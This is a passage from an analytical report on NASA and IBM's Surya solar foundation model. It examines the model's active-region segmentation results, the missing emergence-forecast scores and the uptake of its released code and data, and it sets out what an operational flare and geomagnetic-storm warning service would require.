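Surya's intersection over union (IoU) was 0.768 and a standard U-Net's was 0.688. For Surya, this means that about 77 of every 100 pixels marked as part of an active region by either the model or the label were marked by both. The developers also report the Dice coefficient, which has the same formula as F1 but counts pixels instead of forecasts. It was 0.853 for Surya and 0.801 for the U-Net.

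The procedure makes the labels from a magnetic map that is also one of Surya's 13 input channels. A short program that applies the five steps to this map would have an IoU of 1 and run on an ordinary computer. Surya's IoU of 0.768 therefore doesn't show that it finds active regions better than existing methods. Roy and colleagues justify using a neural network by calling threshold methods brittle and sensitive to noise, but they trained Surya to reproduce the output of such a method. Where the procedure outlines a region poorly, a more accurate outline from Surya would lower its score.

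The result shows that Surya's internal representation keeps a good deal of magnetic detail, although pretraining never required the network to mark boundaries. The procedure keeps patches as small as 100 pixels, less than half the area one token covers, so recovering them is a reasonable check that such small shapes survive compression into tokens. A more demanding test would use outlines drawn by experts, or withhold the magnetic maps so that Surya had to find the regions from ultraviolet light alone.

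Surya's full network is about 40 times as large as the U-Net, although the developers list Surya with 4.1 million parameters in this test and the U-Net with 9.2 million. As in the flare test, Surya's figure counts only the parameters that fine-tuning adjusted, here about 1% of the network. Having few parameters to adjust matters less here than for flares, because a program can produce more than 100,000 labels automatically.

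### The missing score for new active regions

Forecasting emergence means predicting where a new active region will appear before it is visible. In its longer account of the project, NASA lists this among four uses on which the team tested Surya, and describes it as a 24-hour rollout that predicts the strength and location of new regions. The Surya paper also mentions the task in its introduction, but its results include no emergence score, and its longest published image forecast covers 12 hours.

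The SuryaBench paper gives scores for predicting the emergence of active regions, but only for networks other than Surya. The best was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads measurements one step at a time, with a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.118. Two networks with more elaborate designs had errors of about 0.39. The supplement includes graphs for two active regions with the label "HelioFM", which may have been a working name for Surya, but gives no score for them. Surya also has no published result on SuryaBench's sixth task, reconstructing the magnetic field in the corona.

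The best-known recent work on the emergence of active regions uses EarlyDetect, a much smaller model than Surya. Two announcements on 14 August 2026 gave different figures for how far ahead it can predict them. NASA (2026) credited a team from COFFIES, a research centre NASA funds to study flows and magnetic fields in the Sun, and wrote that the model can predict active regions up to 12 hours before they appear. The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), which led the work, gave an average of nearly nine hours in *New AI Model Detects Hidden Signs of Solar Eruptions*. Tognetti (2026) gives a more exact average of 9.24 hours in *AI Spots Hidden Solar Storm Signs 9 Hours Early*. The 12 hours match the furthest ahead that the model forecasts.

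EarlyDetect looks for changes in the sound waves that fill the Sun's interior. Magnetic field rising from below alters the strength of these waves at the surface before any sunspot appears. Tirona, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of the work in *Forecasting Continuum Intensity for Solar Active Region Emergence Prediction using Transformers*. They divided the area around each future active region into a grid of tiles. For each tile, the model takes 110 hours of data on the magnetic field and on the strength of the waves in four frequency bands, and predicts the tile's brightness in visible light over the next 12 hours. A sustained drop in brightness means that a dark sunspot is forming.

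Surya couldn't detect these waves from its own archive. Their frequencies are 2 to 6 millihertz, so each oscillation takes 167 to 500 seconds, and following the fastest requires a measurement at least every 83 seconds. HMI measures the motion of the surface every 45 seconds, but Surya's archive has only one velocity map every 12 minutes. Its 13 channels don't include visible-light brightness either. Surya might still recognise the first traces of new magnetic field at the surface, but it has no access to the main signal from below.

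The evidence for EarlyDetect is also limited. Tirona and colleagues used *SolARED* (2026), a dataset of 50 emerging regions. They discarded four because of poor data, trained on 41 and tested on five. In this version, the average warning was 4.73 hours, about half the figure in the August announcements. The table compares the timing of the predicted and actual drops in brightness.

| Test region | Average over tiles | Range for single tiles | False alarm in another tile |
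|---|---|---|---|
| 11698 | 9.75 hours early | 70 hours early to 61 hours late | yes |
| 11726 | 9.4 hours early | 31 hours early to 18 hours late | no |
| 13165 | 26.25 hours early | 67 hours early to 6 hours late | yes |
| 13179 | 17 hours late | 14 to 21 hours late | no |
| 13183 | 4.75 hours late | 1 to 9 hours late | yes |

The average depends heavily on one region, 13165. Without it, the predictions came 0.65 hours late on average. Because there are only five regions and the results vary widely, the five-region average is uncertain by about seven hours either way.

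The longest warnings are doubtful as well. EarlyDetect forecasts at most 12 hours ahead, so when it predicted a drop 70 hours before the real one, it was predicting something that didn't happen at that time. Tirona and colleagues count this as early detection, but it could equally be a false alarm. The training also encourages early predictions. It adds a penalty whenever the predicted brightness is higher than the real brightness, and none when it is lower:

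timing penalty = average of max(0, predicted − real)

A model trained this way will tend to predict drops too soon even if it has found no warning sign. Counting its alarms in places where no active region emerged would show whether its early predictions come from a real warning sign or from the training. The five test cases can't provide that count, because an active region emerged in each of them.

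Warning times can depend heavily on how a warning is defined. An earlier paper, *Solar Active Regions Emergence Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2024), reported warnings of 10, 29 and 5 hours for three regions. When Tirona and colleagues tested an LSTM with one fixed rule for all regions, requiring the drop to last at least four hours, its warnings came 0.14 hours late on average. They suggest that earlier work may have benefited from adjusting the threshold for each event.

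Forecasting a new active region is also different from forecasting a flare, although NJIT's headline refers to signs of eruptions. Most active regions never produce a strong flare, and those that do may take days to produce one. The main benefit for flare forecasters would be a few more hours to watch a region that might become dangerous. Another COFFIES-funded project aims to predict weeks ahead when large, flare-producing regions are likely to emerge, according to UCAR's *New research takes first step toward advance warnings of space weather*.

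## Use of Surya since its release and what a warning service needs

Researchers have started to build on Surya, but there is no public evidence that any forecasting service runs it. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no trial of the model at NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center, which issues the official US forecasts. The search didn't cover the US Air Force, NASA's office for astronaut radiation, the UK Met Office or the European Space Agency, so any of them could have tried it. NASA described Surya at its release as "a major step towards the use of AI for operational space weather prediction". Most of the remaining steps towards operational use have little to do with the network's design.

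### What NASA, IBM and their partners released

The project published the trained network, its code, its training images and some fine-tuned versions. All the licences allow commercial use.

| Item | Licence |
|---|---|
| Surya 1.0, the pretrained network | Apache 2.0 |
| Code, including a version for IBM's TerraTorch fine-tuning library | Apache 2.0 |
| Image archive | MIT or CC BY 4.0, depending on the page |
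| Fine-tuned solar wind network | Apache 2.0 |
| Georgia State University's fine-tuned flare networks | GPL v3 |

The GPL is the strictest of these licenses. It requires anyone who distributes software built on the networks in *Surya Flare Forecasting Models* to share the source code on the same terms. NASA-IBM AI4Science's solar wind network, *solar_wind_surya*, has no such requirement.

According to terrastackai, the code comes with an installation test that downloads the model and produces the two-hour forecast for 7 January 2014, so anyone with a suitable GPU can recreate the forecast shown in NASA's best-known picture of Surya's output. The test should give an error of 0.317 for that day, which was close to the solar maximum. If the test measures error as the Surya paper does, this is well above the model's two-hour average of 0.224.

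The image archive is a finished dataset, not a live feed. NASA IMPACT's *Surya Bench* page on Amazon's cloud describes a "final version" that ends on 31 July 2024, while the Hugging Face page by Roy and colleagues gives an end date of 31 December 2024. Project scientist Muñoz-Jaramillo says in his slides that users can access the data "in real time", but this means streaming the archive without copying it first.

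Surya 1.0 appears to be the only version so far. In May 2026, PyPI, the public index of Python software, still listed the 4 November 2025 release of the TerraTorch version as the latest. NASA and IBM's next foundation model, which NASA (2026) announced on 10 September, was for the Moon. Sujit Roy, Surya's lead engineer, told UAH, his university in Huntsville, that the team was also working on the atmosphere of Mars.

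### Who uses it

The images seem to attract more users than the model. A December 2025 copy of the model's page, *Surya 1.0*, shows 111 downloads in the previous month. A February 2026 copy of the image archive's page, by Roy, Hegde and colleagues, shows 2,614. These counts don't show how many people downloaded the files, and they leave out anyone who streams the images from Amazon.

For comparison, the US government's AI research programme gave Roy's team about 650,000 hours of GPU time for Surya. UAH puts the value at nearly $5 million. Muñoz-Jaramillo's question, whether such an expense pays off through reuse, doesn't have a clear answer yet. Three papers from 2026 illustrate the range:

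- Bauer and colleagues trained their own flare forecaster, ARENA, on Surya's image archive, and fine-tuned Surya only as a rival to test it against.
- *Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis* adapts Surya itself to images from a ground-based telescope. Muñoz-Jaramillo is one of its authors.
- Goodwin, March and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Solar Flare Soft X-ray Classification With FOXES*, mention Surya but trained a separate network on images of 512 by 512 pixels, using two A100 GPUs. It estimates a flare's X-ray brightness from ultraviolet images.

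Goodwin works at Georgia State, where Surya's flare team is based, so the choice wasn't due to a lack of contact with the project. The FOXES team wants a method that also works for spacecraft elsewhere in the solar system. Many of those spacecraft have no magnetic maps, so a small network that uses only ultraviolet data suits that aim better.

The project has put much of its effort into training new users. More than 100 scientists attended the lectures at its first workshop, in January 2026, and over 30 did the practical work, fine-tuning Surya for 13 to 15 projects, depending on the account. The projects included outlining flare ribbons, finding jets in the corona and reconstructing ultraviolet images from photographs taken in the early 20th century. SpaceML's *Lightning Presentations* says the aim was to "validate" Surya on these tasks, but it gives no scores, and some teams had as few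 as 10 images. The workshop showed that people with little AI experience could fine-tune the model over the internet, without storing tens of terabytes of images themselves. *2nd Surya foundation model workshop* (Muñoz-Jaramillo, 2026) announces another for 14 to 18 September at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

Two reviews from 2026 treat Surya as promising research. In May, Guhathakurta, a co-author of the Surya paper, wrote that the model shows the SDO archive is "large and uniform enough to support this approach", and that such models "may eventually" help to describe conditions throughout the solar system. The review's list of SDO products that forecasters already use doesn't include Surya. *Machine Learning Applications in the Solar Interior and Atmosphere* (2026) calls Surya and Solaris "pioneering efforts", but says their long-term value depends on whether they improve causal understanding,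 forecasts with stated uncertainty, and decisions.

### How forecasters issue flare forecasts today

Public flare forecasts give daily probabilities. NOAA's forecasters publish the chance of flares in each class for each of the next three days, for example 35% for class M and 5% for class X. NOAA also publishes technical discussions, values on its storm scales and plain-language bulletins. Belgium and Japan have their own official forecasts.

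According to Guhathakurta, the forecasters use SDO data directly, as small magnetic maps that software cuts out around each active region. The software also calculates quantities such as each region's total magnetic flux, how sheared its field is and roughly how much energy it could release.

Probabilities for single regions have to be combined into one for the whole Sun. If the regions flare independently, the chance of at least one flare is:

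P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If three regions have 20%, 10% and 5% chances of flaring, the chance that at least one flares is 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 32%. Surya's flare version doesn't need to combine regional chances because it assesses the whole disk at once, but this means a forecaster can't see which region triggered a warning.

To join or replace this routine, a research model needs live images, calibrated probabilities, alarm thresholds that suit its users, a record of real-time forecasts and another source of images in case SDO fails.

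### Live images

Surya's inputs include five HMI maps, and magnetic maps are slow to arrive. *Toward Operational Solar Flare Peak Flux Nowcasting* (2026) gives a delay of about two hours for quick-look versions, and more fully processed versions are generally not available in real time. With a two-hour delay, a two-hour image forecast would be ready only at about the time it describes. The table applies this delay to the three flares that Surya's developers presented, assuming two-hour forecasts. Times are in Universal Time.

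| Flare | Latest input image | Magnetic maps arrive | Flare starts | Flare peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2014 | 16:24 | 18:24 | 18:04 | 18:32 |
| 13 January 2015 | 02:24 | 04:24 | 04:13 | 04:24 |
| 15 March 2015 | 00:12 | 02:12 | 01:15 | 02:13 |

All three forecasts would have come after the flare had started. Engineers could retrain Surya to combine fresh ultraviolet images with older magnetic maps, or run its forecasts further ahead, but nobody has published a test of either on flares. The delay affects the 24-hour yes-or-no forecast less, because it would lose only the first two hours of its window.

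Live images are also less clean than archived ones. Surya's developers left out observations with quality warnings, but a warning service has to issue a forecast every day, even when images are flawed or missing. For about three weeks twice a year, for example, Earth blocks SDO's view of the Sun for up to 72 minutes a day.

### Probabilities and alarm thresholds

Forecast probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often flares occur, so that flares follow about 30% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance. Surya's flare version produces a number between 0 and 1, but no published test checks whether that number is a reliable probability. This is a common gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (2026) argues that most flare models give a single answer without an adequate estimate of its uncertainty. The paper uses conformal prediction, which turns a forecast of flare strength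 into a range wide enough to have contained the true value in, say, 90% of past cases. The range will contain the true value equally often in new cases only if they resemble the past ones, and the solar cycle makes that doubtful.

Calibration matters because users need different thresholds. Suppose protecting against a flare costs C, and an unprotected flare causes a loss of L. Protection pays off on average if the chance of a flare, p, satisfies:

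p × L > C, or p > C / L

Flare forecasts should give calibrated probabilities because users need to act at different thresholds, and a yes-or-no forecast has only one built in. If the harm from postponing a spacewalk is a twentieth of the harm it could prevent, mission control should postpone whenever the chance of a flare is above 5%. A satellite operator whose shutdown costs half as much as the likely damage should wait until the chance reaches 50%.

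*SHAPE* (2026), which describes another flare model, proposes choosing the threshold that gives the highest True Skill Statistic (TSS). For a calibrated forecast, that threshold equals the average flare rate, so it is ideal only for users whose C / L equals that rate.

### A record of real-time forecasts

A service also needs a public record of forecasts issued before the outcome was known. Such a record rules out data leakage and the selection of favourable cases, and it includes days when data were late or missing. Surya has no published record of this kind, although building one doesn't take a large agency. The *Toward Operational Solar Flare Peak Flux Nowcasting* team already runs a public website that estimates how strong a flare in progress will become.

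Building a useful record of forecasts takes time. If strong flares occur on 20% of days, a year has 73 flaring days. If a forecast catches 57% of them, that figure has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The margin is wider in practice because flares cluster. Solar activity peaked in 2024 and should reach its next minimum around 2030 or 2031, so a trial that begins now will record strong flares less and less often.

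### If SDO fails

SDO has been in orbit for almost 17 years, though NASA planned its mission to last five. In August 2025 Engadget, citing a Planetary Society analysis, reported that the White House's proposed budget would cut SDO's operating budget from $14 million to $8 million a year. Members of both parties opposed the proposed NASA cuts, and Congress had not yet settled the budget.

SUVI, the solar imager on NOAA's newer GOES satellites, is the obvious backup for the ultraviolet images, and Goodwin and colleagues name it alongside AIA as a source of such images. Apparently no one has published a test of Surya on SUVI images, and the model couldn't use them as they are. SUVI has six wavelengths, five of which closely match Surya's channels. The other eight of Surya's 13 channels would be empty, because SUVI has no counterpart for three of the AIA channels and GOES carries no instrument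 that maps the Sun's magnetic field. SUVI's images also contain about a tenth as many pixels as AIA's.

Retraining could fill some of the gap, and *Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis* shows one way. Marco Marena and colleagues added a small layer that turns one helium image from a ground telescope into 13 channels. Surya takes two observations as input, so they fed it the result twice. They then trained this layer, small corrections to Surya and a new output layer on up to 679 pairs of helium and SDO images. On 57 test images, the correlation between predicted and real brightness was 0.82 to 0.89, depending on the wavelength.

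This is encouraging for a change of telescope, but it is weak evidence about flares, because Marena and colleagues capped the brightest 1% of pixels in each image, which removes most of what makes a flare stand out. Their method also needs SDO images as the correct answers, so it has to be trained on data from a period when both SDO and its replacement were working. SUVI has observed the Sun alongside SDO since 2017, so it already meets this requirement.

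### Why a flare forecast can't tell a grid operator whether a storm will hit

Geomagnetic storms harm power grids, and most strong storms come from coronal mass ejections (CMEs). Even a perfect flare forecast does not cover whether a CME will accompany the flare, whether that CME will head for Earth, how fast it will travel or which way its magnetic field will point when it arrives.

The magnetic direction matters because Earth's own field points north where it meets the solar wind. A southward field in the CME can connect with it and let energy in, and a northward field mostly can't. A common measure of the driving force is the electric field:

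E = v × Bₛ

Here v is the speed of the plasma and Bₛ is the strength of the southward part of its magnetic field. At 600 kilometres per second and 20 nanotesla southward, E is 12 millivolts per metre, enough for an intense storm if it lasts several hours. If the same field points north, Bₛ is zero and so is E.

Researchers express the resulting storm as the Dst index, which measures how far Earth's magnetic field weakens near the equator. The more negative the value, the stronger the storm. Three recent studies show how much can happen after the eruption, or without a visible one:

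- *Comprehensive MHD modelling of ten successive CMEs driving a historic geomagnetic storm* (2026) reconstructs the storm of May 2024. Even with hindsight, the simulation reached a Dst of only −352 nanotesla, against −518 in reality. Two of the ten CMEs made the solar wind faster but added little to the storm, because the parts that met Earth lacked the necessary magnetic structure.
- *Understanding the Complex Morphology of a Coronal Mass Ejection. III* (2026) traces a severe storm of −213 nanotesla to a southward field that the CME didn't have when it left the Sun. The field formed on the way, as the CME pressed against a boundary between slow and fast solar wind.
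- *An intense geomagnetic storm originated from stealth Coronal Mass Ejection* (2025) describes a CME that was barely noticeable near the Sun and still caused an intense storm. A flare forecast would have been no help.

Direction is the most promising of these quantities for a model like Surya. As a CME leaves the Sun, it drains plasma from the low corona, and the area darkens in ultraviolet images. *The DIRECD coronal mass ejection direction catalog* (2026) infers each CME's path from these dark areas. For 28 events, a formula with two variables had a correlation of 0.7 with storm strength, so it accounted for about half the variation. The formula was fitted to these same events, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

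Neither Surya's published tests nor the six tasks that Roy and colleagues set in SuryaBench cover the direction, speed or magnetic orientation of a CME. The four-day solar wind forecast predicts wind speed near Earth, but not when a particular CME will arrive or which way its magnetic field will point. At the January workshop, one team fine-tuned Surya to forecast Dst three days ahead. SpaceML lists the project but gives no result.

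For now, grid operators get their most reliable information from spacecraft that measure a CME's magnetic field as it passes them, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun. A CME travelling at 600 kilometres per second reaches Earth about 42 minutes later.
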